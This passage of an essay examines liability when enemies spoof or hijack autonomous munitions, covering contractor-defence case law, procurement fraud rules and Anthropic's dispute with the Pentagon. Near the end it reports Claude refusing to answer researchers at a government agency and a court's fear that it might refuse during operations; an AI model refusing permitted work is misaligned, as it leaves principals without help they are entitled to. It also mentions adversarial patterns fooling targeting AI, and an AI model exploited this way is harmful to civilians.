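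State A may therefore owe compensation even though nobody on its side has committed an international crime. Nayak and colleagues cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues for holding states responsible for "war torts" because autonomous weapons can do serious harm without anyone having the intent required for a crime. In the hospital case, the only person with that intent was on the side that exploited the flaw.

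### When the enemy only diverts the weapon

Suppose instead that B broadcasts false satellite signals to protect its tanks, without taking control of the munition, and the munition drifts over the town. Its software misidentifies an ambulance outside the hospital as an armoured vehicle, and it attacks. This time A is the attacker, since A launched the munition and it selected a target as A had designed it to. The ICRC holds that users must ensure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Spoofing near a front is foreseeable, so A would struggle to argue that it could not have anticipated the drift.

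B's position depends partly on whether spoofing is an "attack", which the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. A radio signal can have violent results without being violent itself. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) examines the same ambiguity in countermeasures against military AI. It proposes that foreseeable harm should determine when legal responsibility passes from the weapon's user to whoever takes the countermeasure.

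Applied to spoofing, this would not make B an attacker merely because a diverted munition landed somewhere unexpected. B probably would be an attacker if it chose a false position that it knew would bring the munition to the hospital. The same goes for an army that disguises a school bus as a military vehicle to draw fire. Both use the enemy's weapon against civilians, almost as a hijacker does. The more precisely a side can steer a weapon, the less it can claim that the weapon's owner alone chose where it went.

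Even spoofing that is not an attack is a military operation, and Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all such operations. Article 58 adds a duty to protect civilians under a state's own control from the dangers of military operations, as far as feasible. For the side that spoofs, these duties would reasonably mean:

- choosing a false position that sends weapons over empty ground, if there is a choice;
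- considering where a diverted weapon will come down, still armed, when its fuel or battery runs out;
- warning people in its likely path where time allows;
- changing or stopping the signal after learning that it sends weapons towards civilians.

A crew defending a city at night may have only minutes and can't plot a safe course for every drone. It doesn't have to let a drone reach its target just because diverting it might bring it down elsewhere. More precautions are feasible beforehand, when commanders decide where to put transmitters and which false positions to broadcast. Experience also makes harm easier to foresee. After Russian spoofing sent the first Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace, Russia had reason to expect more. *Corfu Channel* suggests that a state aware of such a danger should at least warn its neighbours, though that case concerned mines in the state's own waters.

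Deception is usually lawful. The protocol permits camouflage, decoys and misinformation but prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting trust in a legal protection and then betraying it. False satellite signals invite no such trust. A pattern that made software classify a tank as an ambulance might be perfidy if the tank then opened fire, but it is unclear whether deceiving a machine counts as winning an adversary's trust. Painting a red cross on the tank would be unlawful whether it deceived a person or a machine, because a separate rule prohibits misuse of the emblem. Kwik observes in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* that few have explored how countermeasures against AI interact with the rules on perfidy and precautions. He is helping to draft a manual on the law of AI in warfare, a project that runs until 2027, according to Völkerrechtsblog's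 *Jonathan Kwik*.

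## What developers owe: contractor liability and the moral duty of care

A programmer who leaves a flaw in a munition is unlikely to face criminal charges if an enemy exploits it, but the victims' families might sue the company that built the munition. American law often protects companies from such suits, and European product-safety law mostly excludes weapons, so a developer may have moral duties that no court would enforce.

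### A shield for military contractors

On 27 April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

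In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices held that federal law can block such a claim, although Congress had passed no statute to that effect. They returned the case to the appeals court because it might have decided facts that belonged to a jury. Under their ruling, the manufacturer of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if:

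- the US government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to those specifications;
- the manufacturer warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The U.S. Supreme Court majority reasoned that choosing a military design often means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that Congress had left such judgements to officials. If juries could second-guess those judgements by holding contractors liable, contractors would raise their prices or refuse to build the design. The defence therefore protects the government's decision, not the quality of the contractor's work. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, nobody in government has chosen the hatch, so the defence doesn't cover the manufacturer's choice of hatch.

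The case was about a hatch, but the same reasoning applied to weapon software suggests these results:

| Flaw that an enemy exploits | Would the shield apply? |
|---|---|
| Officials approved an unencrypted video link, knowing the risk | Yes, because the government made the choice |
| The specification requires authenticated commands, but the code accepts forged ones | No, because the product does not conform |
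| The contract says only that the weapon must "be cyber resilient" | Probably not, unless officials later approved a detailed design |
| Officials ordered a commercial radio by model number, and it has a default password | Probably not, because they did not choose that feature |
| The approved design contains a flaw that nobody noticed | Yes |
| The manufacturer knew of the flaw and kept quiet | No, unless the government already knew |

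The defense applies to lawsuits by civilians as well as soldiers. Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that it would have protected Sikorsky even if the helicopter had crashed on a beach and killed children.

Civilians hurt in combat face another obstacle. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which used the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims, reasoning that American law imposes no duty of reasonable care towards people at whom the military directs authorised force in combat. A lawyer for the victims of a hijacked munition could reply that nobody on the owner's side directed it at them, but *Koohi* shows that courts are reluctant to examine a weapon's design after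 a wartime mistake.

### Why the duty to warn matters for software

The majority in *Boyle* added the warning condition because a manufacturer might lose its contract by telling the government about a danger, and would otherwise face no penalty for keeping quiet.

Developers can stay silent about flaws more easily in software than in hardware. Any inspector can see that a hatch opens outwards, but an official who approves a munition's design documents won't find an undocumented command or a secret key shared by the whole fleet, and the developer may be the only one who knows. Developers also keep learning about flaws after delivery, for instance when another customer reports one. The majority did not address dangers discovered that late, but a company that delivered 500 munitions, found a flaw and delivered another 500 without mentioning it would have a poor claim to protection from liability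 for the second batch.

The condition covers only dangers that the manufacturer knows about. Brennan complained that the defense applies however blatant the defect is, "so long as the contractor missed it". A company that never pays a red team to attack its munition has less to disclose than one that does, so the rule removes the incentive to hide known dangers but leaves some incentive not to look for them.

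The majority considered a stricter test from another appeals court. It would have protected a contractor that helped design the equipment only if the contractor had warned of the risks and of any safer designs it reasonably knew about, and the government had clearly chosen to go ahead. The majority rejected this test because it would discourage contractors from helping with design and expose them to liability unless they identified every defect. That concern is reasonable for software, since nobody finds every flaw in a large program. But a rule could require a competent search rather than a perfect one. The government can write such a rule into the contract, for example by requiring a six-week attack by testers who have the source code.

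### When a company lies about its security

A contractor that promises security and doesn't provide it may have to repay the government under the False Claims Act. The act allows the government to recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a contractor can't escape liability by avoiding evidence that its security falls short. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* notes that a company can be liable for a false certification even if no attack ever happened.

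LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 over its contracts with the US Navy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. The contracts required it to follow NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information on contractors' own networks. Companies score their own compliance on a scale from −203 to 110. The National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) reports that LOGZONE gave itself 110. Government auditors gave it −170 in 2024.

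The gap between the two scores shows why the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme it began phasing into contracts in November 2025. CMMC still lets some companies assess themselves, but it requires outside assessors for many that handle more sensitive information. The LOGZONE case was about the underlying standard, which CMMC checks. DefenseScoop (2026) points out that LOGZONE's failings did not explicitly violate CMMC itself.

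These rules protect data, not the weapon itself. Arnold & Porter's *NIST SP Standards Strike Again* (2025) describes how Swiss Automation, which machines precision parts, settled for about $420,000 in December 2025 over poor protection of technical drawings. Protecting such data makes weapons somewhat safer, because an enemy who steals drawings or source code can search them for flaws in private. But a company could score the full 110 points and still deliver a drone with a default password.

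The False Claims Act can apply when a seller misrepresents a product's security. In July 2025 the biotechnology company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies gene-sequencing machines with software vulnerabilities. A similar case about a munition would be much easier to bring if the contract contained a specific security requirement, which the weapon contracts GAO examined often lacked. Any money recovered would go to the government and perhaps a whistleblower, not to people the munition had injured.

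### European product law leaves weapons out

The European Union's AI Act (2024) does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble explains that national security is the responsibility of member states, and that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

The act will require developers of high-risk civilian systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and adversarial examples, which are among the attacks that worry weapon designers. Software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, so the act will require more of its developer on data poisoning than of the developer of a loitering munition.

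The Cyber Resilience Act (2024), which covers hardware and software generally, will require manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and to provide security updates. It excludes products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence. Many components are still covered because they were not made exclusively for those purposes. A radio module on general sale has to comply even if a weapon manufacturer buys it, but the finished weapon does not. The preamble encourages member states to give excluded products the same protection or better, so the decision rests with each country's defence ministry.

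### The moral case for hardening before launch

A developer knows things about its weapon that nobody else does, such as which parts its engineers wrote in a hurry, which library they never checked and which test they skipped. People near the target know nothing about the weapon. A ministry can hire testers, but the Pentagon's test teams have sometimes had only days with a system.

The developer can also repair a flaw with the least work, especially before delivery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding a check on incoming commands takes an engineer 40 hours during development. After the army has received 1,000 munitions, technicians might need two hours to open, update and retest each one, or 2,000 hours in all. That is 50 times as much work, and each munition remains vulnerable until it is updated.

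American judges have long used a simple test for whether someone should have taken a precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if

*B* < *PL*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Early repair keeps *B* low. A large warhead or a flaw shared by a whole fleet makes *L* high.

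Hand's test doesn't depend on who suffers the loss. The army that buys a munition has agreed to the risk, and so, in a weaker sense, have the soldiers who launch it, but a patient in a hospital within its range has not. She may not know the weapon exists, she can't protect herself from it, and if she lives on the enemy's side she gains nothing from its use. Imposing the risk on her requires more justification than imposing it on someone who accepted it in return for a benefit.

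The philosopher Michael Walzer gave an influential account of what soldiers owe civilians in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He starts from the doctrine of double effect, which permits an attack that kills civilians as a side effect if the attackers do not intend those deaths and the deaths are not excessive. Walzer thought this was too easy to satisfy. He held that attackers must also try to reduce the danger to civilians and accept risks to themselves in doing so. One of his examples comes from a British soldier's memoir of the First World War. Before throwing grenades into cellars where Germans might be hiding, the soldier's unit shouted down in case there were civilians inside. The shout gave any Germans a chance to fire first, and Walzer thought the soldiers were right to take that risk.

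Walzer was writing about soldiers, but the principle extends easily to people who prepare weapons away from danger. A developer who hardens a munition gives up money and time, which is far less than the men at the cellar risked. Walzer thought the duty had limits, because an army that accepted every risk to avoid harming civilians could not fight. A developer likewise doesn't have to eliminate every flaw before delivery.

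Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) is about who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. Sparrow accepts that the programmers are to blame if they were negligent. He thinks it is unfair to blame them if they told the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong target, or if it made choices they could not have predicted. He also thinks it is unfair to blame a commander who could not control those choices, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Because he holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons is unethical. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens replied in 2015 that a commander could solve this problem by accepting responsibility in advance.

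Hacking usually leaves no gap in responsibility. When an enemy steers a munition into a hospital, the enemy has chosen the target, and a developer who ignored a known flaw has been negligent in the ordinary sense. Responsibility is harder to assign when a painted pattern fools a trained model, because the developer may have been unable to predict that particular mistake. Even so, the developer could foresee that an enemy would look for such patterns, and could test the model against them.

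Sparrow's point about warnings resembles the third condition in *Boyle*, since in both cases a developer who discloses a danger passes much of the responsibility to whoever goes ahead anyway. This transfer is fair only if the warning is specific enough to act on. A commander who reads that a munition "accepts forged commands within two kilometres of a transmitter" knows where not to use it, but can do little with a warning that it "may be vulnerable to cyberattack".

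### What if delay costs soldiers' lives?

Soldiers may die for lack of a weapon while engineers harden it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a munition has a 2% chance of being hijacked during its service, and that a hijacking would kill 200 people. The expected number of deaths is four (0.02 × 200). Suppose also that repairing the flaw takes three months, and that two soldiers die for each month the army fights without the munition, so the delay leads to six deaths. If Hand's test is applied with lives on both sides, *B* is six and *PL* is four, which favours fielding the munition unrepaired.

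The sum gives all ten deaths equal weight. The six are soldiers, and the four are an average over 200 people, who would mostly be civilians. If a civilian's death counts for more than 1.5 times as much as a soldier's (6 ÷ 4), the answer reverses.

Philosophers disagree about that weight. In a 2005 paper on Israel's fight against terrorism, Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued that a state should put its own soldiers' safety above the safety of civilians who are neither its citizens nor under its control. They pointed out that a conscript is a citizen in uniform. Walzer and Avishai Margalit answered in 2009 that soldiers must accept extra risk to spare civilians on either side, because the soldiers create the danger. This reply applies well to the hijacked munition, because the hospital would not be in danger if the army had not launched a weapon that an enemy could steer.

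Consent does not clearly separate the two groups either, since many soldiers are conscripts. If the delayed weapon would have shot down drones over a city, the two people who die each month may be civilians too. Accepting some risk of hijacking is then much easier to justify, particularly if a hijacked interceptor would endanger the same people as the drones.

The 2% estimate of hijacking risk is the least reliable number in the calculation. Fielding and delay would lead to the same number of expected deaths at 3% (6 ÷ 200), so a small error could change the answer. Showing with 95% confidence that a random attack succeeds less than 2% of the time would take about 150 trials with no successful attack, and an enemy does not attack at random. The estimate of two deaths a month is also uncertain, but an army at war has casualty records to base it on, while it may have no record of hijackings.

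Uncertainty also creates an option that the original sum leaves out, which is to find out more. Suppose the 2% is an average of two possibilities. There is a 90% chance that the flaw is minor, with a 0.5% risk of hijacking, and a 10% chance that it is serious, with a risk of 15.5% (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 15.5% = 2%). A red team could tell which within a month, and the army would then spend two more months on repairs only if the flaw was serious:

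| Plan | Expected deaths from delay | Expected deaths from hijacking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field now | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Repair for three months, then field | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Test for a month, repair only a serious flaw | 2.4 | 0.9 | 3.3 |

The short test is better than both of the other plans only if the red team would recognise a serious flaw at least about three times in four. If it would recognise one just half the time, the total rises to about 4.7, and fielding at once is better than spending the month on the test.

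The army could also field the munition before it is repaired, but only in open country, where a hijacker would find few people to kill.

### What if the enemy will field such weapons anyway?

An enemy who skips security testing can field autonomous weapons sooner, as Russia has apparently done with the V2U. A government that waits for perfect security might lose ground, or a war, to one that doesn't. This is a serious argument against refusing to build such weapons, but a much weaker one for building them without protection, because the same enemy is the most likely to exploit their flaws. A munition that Russia could hack and redirect against Ukrainian forces would not help Ukraine keep up with Russia.

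The argument for postponing a repair is stronger when the repair is slow and the flaw is hard to exploit. If the front might collapse within a month, a developer could reasonably postpone defending against an attack that requires a captured weapon and a year of laboratory work, but not a fix as quick as changing a default password.

Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations to civilians. The moral duty remains too, because a hospital patient has done nothing to lose her protection, whatever weapons her government fields.

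### What if the decision belongs to the buyer?

A developer might reply that it builds what the government orders. Elected governments decide how to fight and answer to voters for it, while engineers and shareholders do neither. The majority in *Boyle* relied on a similar idea when it left the balance between safety and effectiveness to officials. An engineer who secretly reduced a munition's range because she thought the army would misuse it would be making a decision that belonged to the government.

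A buyer can decide only from what it knows, and the developer controls much of that information. The developer therefore has a duty to disclose flaws even if the government makes every decision about the weapon. When a flaw is easy to fix, disclosure may not be enough, just as a bridge builder who knows that a bolt is cracked should replace it rather than only report it.

The government also can't consent on behalf of people it doesn't represent. A ministry can accept a risk to its own budget and, within limits, to its own soldiers, but its signing a contract gives foreign civilians no reason to accept a risk to themselves.

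A developer can also decline to sell. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, asks members in its code of ethics to design systems that are "robustly and usably secure". It adds that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to implement the system. If a developer declines, the government can still buy elsewhere or build the weapon itself. Declining is more contentious when the developer is one of a few companies that can supply the product, or when it sells the product but forbids some uses.

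### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, forbade some uses of them. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was preparing to put Claude on an internal platform and asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

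Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), dated 27 February, gives the company's reason for its restriction on weapons: "we do not believe that today's frontier AI models are reliable enough". The company argued that using them in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American troops and civilians, and said that, as far as it knew, neither of its two restrictions had affected any government mission. The day before, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

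The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say. In an undisputed account of a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons developers, so a product they can't use for weapons is a risk to the supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic also prohibits use for battlefield management and weapons development, which is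 broader than the two restrictions the court described.

Anthropic's argument about reliability concerns mistakes that a model makes when nobody is interfering with it, such as misjudging whether a person is a combatant, so hardening against hacking would not prevent them. The restriction also offered no protection against a hijacker, because it existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

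The Pentagon's security argument concerned Anthropic itself. It claimed that the company could manipulate Claude after installation, but later abandoned that claim. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer that maintains its software can send updates. A buyer who checks each update before installing it gains some protection against both a hostile supplier and an enemy who has broken into a trustworthy one.

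Anthropic was not the only company to set limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepts some restrictions of this kind, though the two companies' terms may differ in ways outsiders can't see.

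On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military. The formal designations followed in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law, as the majority read it, requires only a reasonable concern about risk, not bad intent. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that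 Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. The California court had given the refusal little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The evidence about the possible operation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

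The dispute may affect what other developers disclose. In *Boyle*, the justices worried that a manufacturer would hide a danger if revealing it might disrupt the contract. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for restricting a use, not simply for warning about it, and a company could give the same warning without the restriction. But a developer may still decide to say less after seeing a rival describe its own product as unready and then lose its contracts. Seventeen former national security officials argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that no company can promise safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. By contrast, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier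 creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a product that a mission depends on.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November, so the appeals court's ruling stood and the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude from its contracts.
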